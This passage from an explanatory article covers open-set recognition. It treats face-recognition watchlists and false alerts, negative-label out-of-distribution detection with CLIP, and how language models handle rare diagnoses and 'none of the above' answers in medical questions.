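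That contest directly compared known and unknown unknowns. The organisers hid the identities of some students, and put photographs of some of them (the known unknowns) in the training set but left out the others (the unknown unknowns). Two entries modelled unknown people as a separate class. Surprisingly, they were worse at rejecting the strangers they had trained on than the new ones. Günther, Hu and colleagues blame wrong labels in the training set, so this result is weak evidence about outlier classes in general.

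*Watchlist Challenge* (Kasım, Boult and colleagues, 2024) reports on the third contest, which used corrected labels and a watchlist of 1,000 people with ten photographs each. The test images contained 57,368 labelled faces, 25,856 of which belonged to people who were not on the watchlist or whom nobody had identified. Where possible, the organisers took a person's test images from a different sequence than the watchlist photographs, so that systems could not rely on the same clothes and lighting.

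One entry, MEL, trained an adapter on the watchlist together with an "unknown" class made up of 1,600 other people from the contest's validation images. MEL used the face vectors from another entry, AdaFace, so comparing the two shows what the extra training added. The table gives the share of known faces identified correctly at different limits on false identifications. DERMALOG is a commercial system.

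| Entry | 1 false identification per 1,000 images | 1 per 100 images | 1 per 10 images | 1 per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdaFace | 11.1% | 31.6% | 74.3% | 92.1% |
| MEL (AdaFace with unknown class) | 12.0% | 32.6% | 74.6% | 88.6% |
| DERMALOG (F3Y640L) | 16.4% | 37.0% | 72.3% | 79.0% |

Training on 1,600 strangers from the same campus improved the results by about 1 point at the strict limits but worsened them by 3.5 points at the loosest. DERMALOG gained more at the strict limits, probably because it discards poor-quality faces before trying to recognise them. Discarding those faces also explains why it identified fewer people at the loosest limit.

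The best entries could reject 90% of the unlisted faces while correctly naming nearly 80% of the known ones, or about 1.2 of the roughly 1.5 known faces in an average image. They gave the other 10% of unlisted faces a wrong name. To get even these results, an operator has to choose the right threshold in advance. When Kasım and colleagues set thresholds on the validation images, some entries produced quite different numbers of false identifications on the test images.

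### Official tests by NIST

Commercial systems do far better on good photographs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests them on large collections that developers never see, and measures two kinds of error. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people outside the gallery that return at least one match above the threshold. The miss rate is the share of searches for enrolled people that fail to find them. According to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N*, NIST fixes the false positive rate at three in 1,000 searches and compares miss rates. ID Tech Wire reported in 2024 that a system from the company Innovatrics missed 0.11% of enrolled people at a stricter limit of one in 1,000.

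Results have continued to improve. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor, says it came first in all of NIST's searches with police mugshots, including one against a gallery of 12 million people. It also reports over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry in a test matching border photographs to visa photographs.

In the slides *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), who heads these tests at NIST, states that a search with a leading algorithm will succeed "100% of the time" if the person is in the gallery, the enrolled photograph is not too old, and the search image is genuine and of reasonable quality. The first condition excludes the open-set problem, in which the person may not be in the gallery.

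Moving crowds are harder than mugshots, but systems have improved there too. Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025), in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, compare the best algorithms of 2015 and 2024 on the same footage, with the same number of false positives allowed:

| Setting | Gallery size | Hours of video | False positives allowed | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
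| Public space | 4,800 | 10 | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 133 | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 48 | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| Video journalism | 935 | 12 | 100 | 62% | 20% |

In the concourse, the best 2024 algorithm found 95% of the people it was looking for, with about one false positive every five hours. That is far better than the false alarm every minute in the 2017 airport example, although only 50 actors played the people to be found. The video journalism was harder because it often showed the celebrities from the side and the enrolled photographs varied in quality. Hom and colleagues do not attribute the gains to outlier classes, and commercial developers rarely publish their training methods. Better face vectors alone can reduce false matches, because the vectors of different people are further apart.

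### Why large galleries and rare targets cause false alerts

A stranger has to be rejected by every comparison in the gallery, and one mistake is enough to cause an alert. If each comparison has a chance f of a false match, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match in a gallery of N faces is

1 − (1 − f)^N

Suppose f, the chance that a stranger falsely matches any one face in the gallery, is one in a million. A stranger then triggers an alert about 0.1% of the time in a gallery of 1,000 faces and 63% of the time in a gallery of a million. To keep the rate at 0.1% in a gallery of 12 million, f would have to be about one in 12 billion.

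Real comparisons are not independent. A woman whose identical twin is in the gallery will probably trigger an alert however small the gallery is, and about 0.7% of people in the United States are identical twins. Errors also vary between groups. In one example from Grother, a threshold set to produce false matches in 0.2% of searches produced them in about 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women and 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men. An extreme value machine could correct some of this by giving a smaller λ to people whom the network tends to confuse, but only if the training photographs included enough people from each group.

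The share of alerts that are correct also depends on how many wanted people walk past. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 passers-by are on the watchlist, that the system catches 90% of them, and that 0.1% of the rest trigger alerts:

- Correct alerts: 90% of 10 = 9
- False alerts: 0.1% of 99,990 = about 100
- Share of alerts that are correct: 9 / 109 = about 8%

An officer who trusted every alert would stop about 11 innocent people for each wanted person. For half the alerts to be right, the false alert rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000. A stricter threshold can achieve this, but the system will also miss more wanted people.

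Shortening the watchlist may not raise the share of alerts that are correct. If police cut the list from 1,000 names to 100 at random, false alerts would fall from about 100 to 10, but the expected number of correct alerts would fall from 9 to 0.9, so the share would still be 8%. It would rise only if police kept the names of people who were especially likely to pass that camera.

Hom and colleagues cite a case in which false alerts led a regulator to act. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition in its shops. The US Federal Trade Commission found that the system "generated thousands of false-positive matches" and in 2023 banned the company from using such technology for five years.

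### Police searches and wrongful arrests

A live camera needs a threshold because nobody could check a list of candidates for every passer-by. Detectives who have one picture of a suspect can search without one. In this mode, as Grother explains, the system returns a fixed number of candidates, for example the eight most similar people in the gallery, however low their scores. If the culprit is not enrolled, all eight are the wrong person, and the algorithm's false alarm rate is 100%. Like a closed-set classifier, the search cannot answer "none of these". Adding an outlier class would make no difference unless the system could also return an empty list.

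Police have good reason to search this way, because pictures from crime scenes are often poor and even a correct match may then get a low score. NIST (2019) found that in at least 5% of images the search often ranked the right person first, but with a score too weak to distinguish from a false match. A threshold would have discarded those leads. A detective could not look through millions of photographs by hand, but can check each candidate against other evidence, such as where the person was at the time. The police case for these searches therefore depends on treating the result as a lead and having a human make the decision.

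This safeguard has failed. Grother cites the wrongful arrests of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey. In both cases, a face search had returned a photograph of the wrong man, and the people who handled the result did not stop the error.

Human review is less reliable than it sounds because comparing unfamiliar faces is difficult. In research that Grother cites, the best algorithms matched or outperformed most trained examiners. People may still be better at ruling out a match, for instance by noticing a small mark that appears in only one photograph. But the search makes their task harder by picking the closest lookalikes from the whole gallery, and the larger the gallery, the more convincing the best wrong candidate is likely to be.

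Some police searches do use a threshold. In Grother's illustration of a search with Clearview AI, a commercial system, the investigator starts with a threshold of 45 and gets no results, because the best candidates score 43.1 and 42.8. The investigator can stop there, or lower the threshold to 42 and get two leads to compare with the picture and investigate separately. A threshold allows the system to return no candidates, but an investigator under pressure to solve a case can keep lowering it until the system returns a name.

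## Do models that are not tied to a fixed list avoid the problem?

Image-and-text models can recognise new things by name without retraining, much as face recognition systems can enrol new people. OpenAI trained the best-known one, CLIP, on a huge collection of pictures and captions, with no list of classes, so that a picture and its caption produce similar vectors. A hospital might therefore hope that such a model would recognise an abscess as readily as a glioma.

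However, the list comes back when somebody uses the model. The user types the candidate labels, and CLIP turns each one into a vector t, usually inside a phrase such as "a photo of a …". It turns the picture into a vector v, compares v with every label by cosine similarity, and applies softmax:

pᵢ = exp[cos(v, tᵢ)/τ] / {exp[cos(v, t₁)/τ] + … + exp[cos(v, tₖ)/τ]}

The temperature τ is a small number that magnifies the differences in similarity. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses 0.01, because the similarity is typically only about 0.3 for a matching label and 0.1 for a wrong one.

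If the abscess scan has similarities of 0.27 to "glioma", 0.24 to "meningioma" and 0.23 to "pituitary tumour", dividing by 0.01 gives 27, 24 and 23. The gaps between these are the same as between the logits 4, 1 and 0 in the earlier example, so glioma again gets 93.6%. If the user also types "brain abscess" and its similarity is 0.29, abscess gets 87% and glioma drops to 12%. This is a real advance, because the hospital has added a disease without collecting scans or retraining, but somebody still had to think of abscesses. PanDerm also had to choose from a list, despite its broad training: the 2026 skin study gave it nine categories.

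### An outlier class made of words

Nobody can type the name of every possible condition, but a program can add words by the thousand. Jiang and colleagues' method, NegLabel, adds "negative labels", which are words for things outside the task. Together they act as an outlier class made of text. The method works as follows:

1. It takes tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a database of English words, and turns each into a vector with CLIP.
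2. It measures how far each word lies from the known labels. It uses the 5th percentile of these distances, so a word counts as close if it resembles even a few of the known labels.
3. It keeps the 10,000 words that lie farthest away.
4. For each picture, it adds up exp[cos(v, t)/τ] over the known labels to get A, and over the negative labels to get B. The score is A / (A + B).
5. To limit the damage from a chance match, it splits the words into 100 groups, calculates a score with each group, and averages the scores.

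If the best-matching negative label in a group has a similarity of 0.28 to the abscess scan and the others are far lower, the score is 28%. If the best match is only 0.24, the score is 96%. Because A covers all three tumours together, a scan does not score lower just because it could show either of two tumours.

Jiang and colleagues use a simple model to explain why so many words help. Suppose each word has a 1% chance of seeming to match a known picture and a 2% chance of seeming to match an unknown one. With 100 words, the expected number of matches is 1 for a known picture and 2 for an unknown one, and random variation easily hides the difference. With 10,000 words, the expected numbers are 100 and 200, with standard deviations of about 10 and 14. They assume that the words behave independently and that unknown pictures match more of them. If an abscess scan matches unrelated words no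 more often than a glioma scan does, adding words won't help tell the two apart.

The table shows the FPR at 95% TPR when the known labels are the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For the third column of figures, the researchers gave CLIP the true names of the unknown classes, which a hospital could not do for a disease nobody had thought of. The last column is from *TINS* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a newer method.

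| Unknown images | Softmax confidence, known labels only | NegLabel | True names supplied | TINS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plants (iNaturalist) | 32.2% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Scenes (SUN) | 38.8% | 20.5% | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Scenes (Places) | 46.2% | 35.6% | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Textures | 58.5% | 43.6% | 24.9% | 10.1% |
| Average | 43.9% | 25.4% | 14.7% | 6.7% |

NegLabel does best on plants. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to ImageNet's many animal and food classes, whose names are very different from plant names. Photographs of scenes are harder because they often contain objects that resemble the known classes. Even when their true names were supplied, a quarter of the textures were mistaken for known classes, so the right words help only if CLIP can match them to the picture.

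### Do negative labels share the limits of image outliers?

NegLabel discards words that resemble the known labels. This makes sense for "brain tumour", which would match every glioma, but "brain abscess" probably lies close to "glioma" too, so the rule tends to discard the names of unknown classes that resemble known ones. Words can also be too distant to help. With only the 100 most distant words, the AUROC was 53%, compared with 90% for 100 words chosen at random, because the most distant words were about equally irrelevant to known and unknown pictures. The digit network described earlier had a similar problem when its training outliers were photographs instead of letters. Adding too many words also worsens the results. The average FPR rose from 25.4% with 10,000 words to 31.7% with 50,000.

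TINS tries to learn better negative labels from the pictures that arrive during use. When a picture scores below 0.3, TINS treats it as a possible unknown and invents a "word" for it, meaning a vector that CLIP can read as if it were a word in a caption. It adjusts this vector in 30 steps to reduce

loss = 1 − cos(t, v) + 0.3 × average over known classes of [1 + cos(t, μ_c)]

Here t is the resulting text vector, v is the picture's vector, and μ_c is the average vector of a few example images of class c. The first part pulls the invented word towards the new picture, and the second is a penalty that pushes it away from the known classes. The penalty is a safeguard, because some low-scoring pictures will belong to known classes, and learning from them could teach the system to reject more pictures like them. When Yang and colleagues removed the penalty and their other safeguards, the average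 FPR was 44.3%, worse than NegLabel's.

Like the guarantee based on unlabelled clinic scans, TINS uses information about the unknowns that actually turn up. That helps if they are distinctive enough to trigger its learning step. An abscess scan with a score of 96% would never trigger it. If another abscess scan did, TINS would push the word it invented for that scan away from the gliomas the scan resembles.

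The results for near and far unknowns are consistent with this. On the OpenOOD benchmark with ImageNet, Yang and colleagues report that softmax confidence over the known labels let through 79.0% of near unknowns and 68.5% of far ones. NegLabel reduced these to 69.5% and 23.7%, and TINS to 57.9% and 13.0%. Words have therefore helped with far unknowns about as much as image outliers did, and with fewer resources, but most near unknowns still get through.

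Other successors change where the words come from. *NegAS* (2026), a method for detecting objects in photographs, uses a language model to suggest words and keeps those least similar to the known labels. A hospital might do better to ask a language model which conditions look like a glioma on a scan and add all of them as labels instead. "Brain abscess" would probably be among them, although the image-and-text model would still have to distinguish it from a glioma.

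### Six chest X-ray findings without training labels

*CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest that tested how well image-and-text models recognise medical findings without labelled examples of them. Entrants received 142,928 chest X-rays from a Spanish collection, with labels for 30 findings. The organisers withheld the labels for six others: enlarged lymph nodes (adenopathy), air pockets in the lung (bullae), an enlarged thyroid (goitre), dead tissue (infarction), low bone density (osteopenia) and a curved spine (scoliosis). Entrants could use the names of these six findings but could not train on images labelled with them.

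The organisers split 505 images of the six findings from the same collection into 200 for development and 305 for the final test, then added 79 images from the US National Institutes of Health to the test. The main score was mean average precision. For each finding, a program ranks all the images by how likely they are to show it. At each image that does show the finding, the organisers calculate the share of images up to that point in the ranking that show it. They average these shares for each finding, then average the six results. A perfect ranking scores 1.

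The winner scored 0.43, with an AUROC of 81%. The next two teams scored 0.31 and 0.22, with AUROCs of 67% and 59%. The organisers' shorter paper, *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026), reports that three entries tied at 0.17 with an AUROC of 50%, which is chance level, so guessing would score about 0.17. On the 30 labelled findings, the winner scored 0.59, but guessing scored only about 0.06 there, so comparing 0.59 with 0.43 understates the drop. The winner's AUROC, which does not depend on how common a finding is, fell from 93% to 81%.

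The winner did well on some findings. Its average precision was 0.64 for bullae and 0.62 for goitre, though each appeared in only about 9% of the images. It was 0.88 for scoliosis, which is less impressive because 71% of the images showed it. Average precision was only 0.31 for enlarged lymph nodes and 0.13 for osteopenia. It was 0.02 for infarction, but only three images showed it.

The winning program ranked cases well but made poor decisions. At the contest's fixed cut-off, it detected an average of only 10% of the cases of each finding. The runner-up detected 49%, with a slightly larger share of false alarms. As in the skin cancer contest, the winner's scores contained information that was lost when the cut-off was applied.

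The contest tested whether a program can find something when given its name, which is easier than noticing something nobody has named. Every test image showed at least one of the six findings, and the programs were given all six names, so the task was to choose from a new list. A program that ranks goitres well when given the name might never report one without it. The "unseen" findings were unlabelled, but they were not necessarily new to the programs. The winning team used a model that other researchers had trained on X-rays and text from another hospital, and that text may well have mentioned curved spines or goitres.

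### Rare diseases in written cases

Language models that answer in free text are not limited to a list of diseases unless the user supplies one. They can write "brain abscess" as easily as "glioma", and the best of them now diagnose many diseases too rare to have a class in any specialised classifier.

Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, tested GPT-6 Sol, one of OpenAI's leading models, on 915 difficult cases published in ten major journals. The benchmark excludes cases that language models solved easily, and its wrong options are based on the mistakes of earlier reasoning models. GPT-6 Sol still chose the correct diagnosis from four options 82.4% of the time. It also solved 28 of 34 case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with six options. In the journal's reader polls on these cases, the correct diagnosis averaged 31.2% of the votes.

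In a second study, *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026) tested models on 70 cases, most of them published reports of rare rheumatic diseases and the conditions that doctors must distinguish from them. In 52 cases, the correct diagnosis was among the 5 to 18 options. GPT-6 Sol got 76.9% of these right without extra training for the task, compared with 9.6% expected from guessing. An earlier test of the same 70 cases offered no options, and the best of ten systems still put the correct diagnosis first in 57.1% of them.

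These models received written cases, in which a doctor had already decided what was worth describing. For the journal's case challenges, the researchers replaced the pictures with their captions. Working from the phrase "a ring-shaped lesion in a patient with fever" is easier than working from a scan, where the model must first detect the ring. Some of the published solutions may also have been in GPT-6 Sol's training data.

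Memorization does not seem to explain most of the models' success on medical questions, though. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, showed models only the answer options from exam questions and asked them to reconstruct the questions. The strongest models could do this for about one question in four, which suggests that they had seen those questions before. Yet they answered the other questions about as accurately.

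The options themselves helped much more. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld them and asked for an answer in free text, the models' average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Accuracy fell most for the two models designed for medicine. Part of the drop may come from questions that have several reasonable answers without the options, since the researchers accepted only answers that matched the original key. But free text also removes the help that a list gives, because a list narrows the search and a model can sometimes recognise a diagnosis that it would not have produced unaided.

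Doctors can reduce the risk by asking a model what else a patient might have. If the model lists "abscess" second, after "glioma", somebody may check for an infection. But models are worse at this than at naming a single likely diagnosis. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 32 models that had to request clinical information one item at a time. The models averaged 66.6% on the diagnosis but 43.6% on weighing the alternatives, which was every model's weakest skill. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports a similar gap in a study by Arya Rao and colleagues at Harvard Medical School.

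### When "none of the above" is correct

Several studies have tested whether language models notice that the right answer is missing. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues replaced the correct answer to each of 100 medical exam questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. All six models did worse on the changed questions. Accuracy dropped from 93% to 84% for DeepSeek-R1, from 96% to 79% for o3-mini, and from 81% to 43% for Llama-3.3-70B.

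Bedi and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the models rely partly on familiar patterns instead of reasoning. The change also made the questions harder, because a model had to rule out every other option instead of recognising one good answer. However, a model could have scored 100% on the changed questions without reasoning, by always choosing "None of the other answers".

*When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) found the same weakness in models that answer questions about videos. When the researchers removed the correct answer, the models usually chose the most plausible wrong one, with almost the same confidence as before. They gave "None of the above" a probability near zero. One model, Qwen3-VL-8B, still failed to choose that option when the researchers moved it to each of the four positions.

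Newer models can do much better. *DialToM* (2026), which tests predictions about conversations, measures how often models choose "None of the Above" both when it is correct and when it is wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it 93% to 99% of the time when it was correct, depending on the subject, and at most 4% of the time when it was wrong. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 53% to 76% of the time when it was correct.

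Late-2026 results on medical exam questions are less encouraging. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho gave GPT-6 Sol 1,373 questions, each with "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer" among the options. It chose "None of the above" in 73.9% of the 115 questions where that was correct, but "I don't know" in only 8.6% of the 162 questions that called for it, including faulty questions and questions about a nonexistent organ. These 277 questions account for about 178 of its 237 errors. On the other 1,096, it was right about 95% of the time. It gave a probability of at least 90% for 180 of its wrong answers, so a doctor could not have relied on its stated confidence to find them.

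The rheumatology study included 18 cases in which none of the listed diagnoses was correct. When the researchers added "None of the above" to the options, GPT-6 Sol never chose it for these cases. The sample is small, and these were probably the hardest of the 70 cases, because the options came from diagnoses that language models had suggested in the earlier study, and apparently none of those models had suggested the right one. The contrast with the 73.9% on exam questions may be another case of near and far unknowns. The wrong options in an exam question are often easy to rule out, while a case of a rare disease can fit several wrong diagnoses almost as well as the right one.

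Some new products deliberately return to a closed list. In September 2026 the company TypeSafe AI released Jev, a "System One" model that reads a case and gives a probability for each answer the user has listed. Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues report that within a month leaderboards listed more than 100 models of this kind, including some from OpenAI and Microsoft. These models are fast and cheap and cannot invent an option, but they also cannot name a disease that the user left out. The user can add "None of the above", but when the researchers ran GPT-6 Luna in this way, it chose that option in only 4 of the 18 cases.
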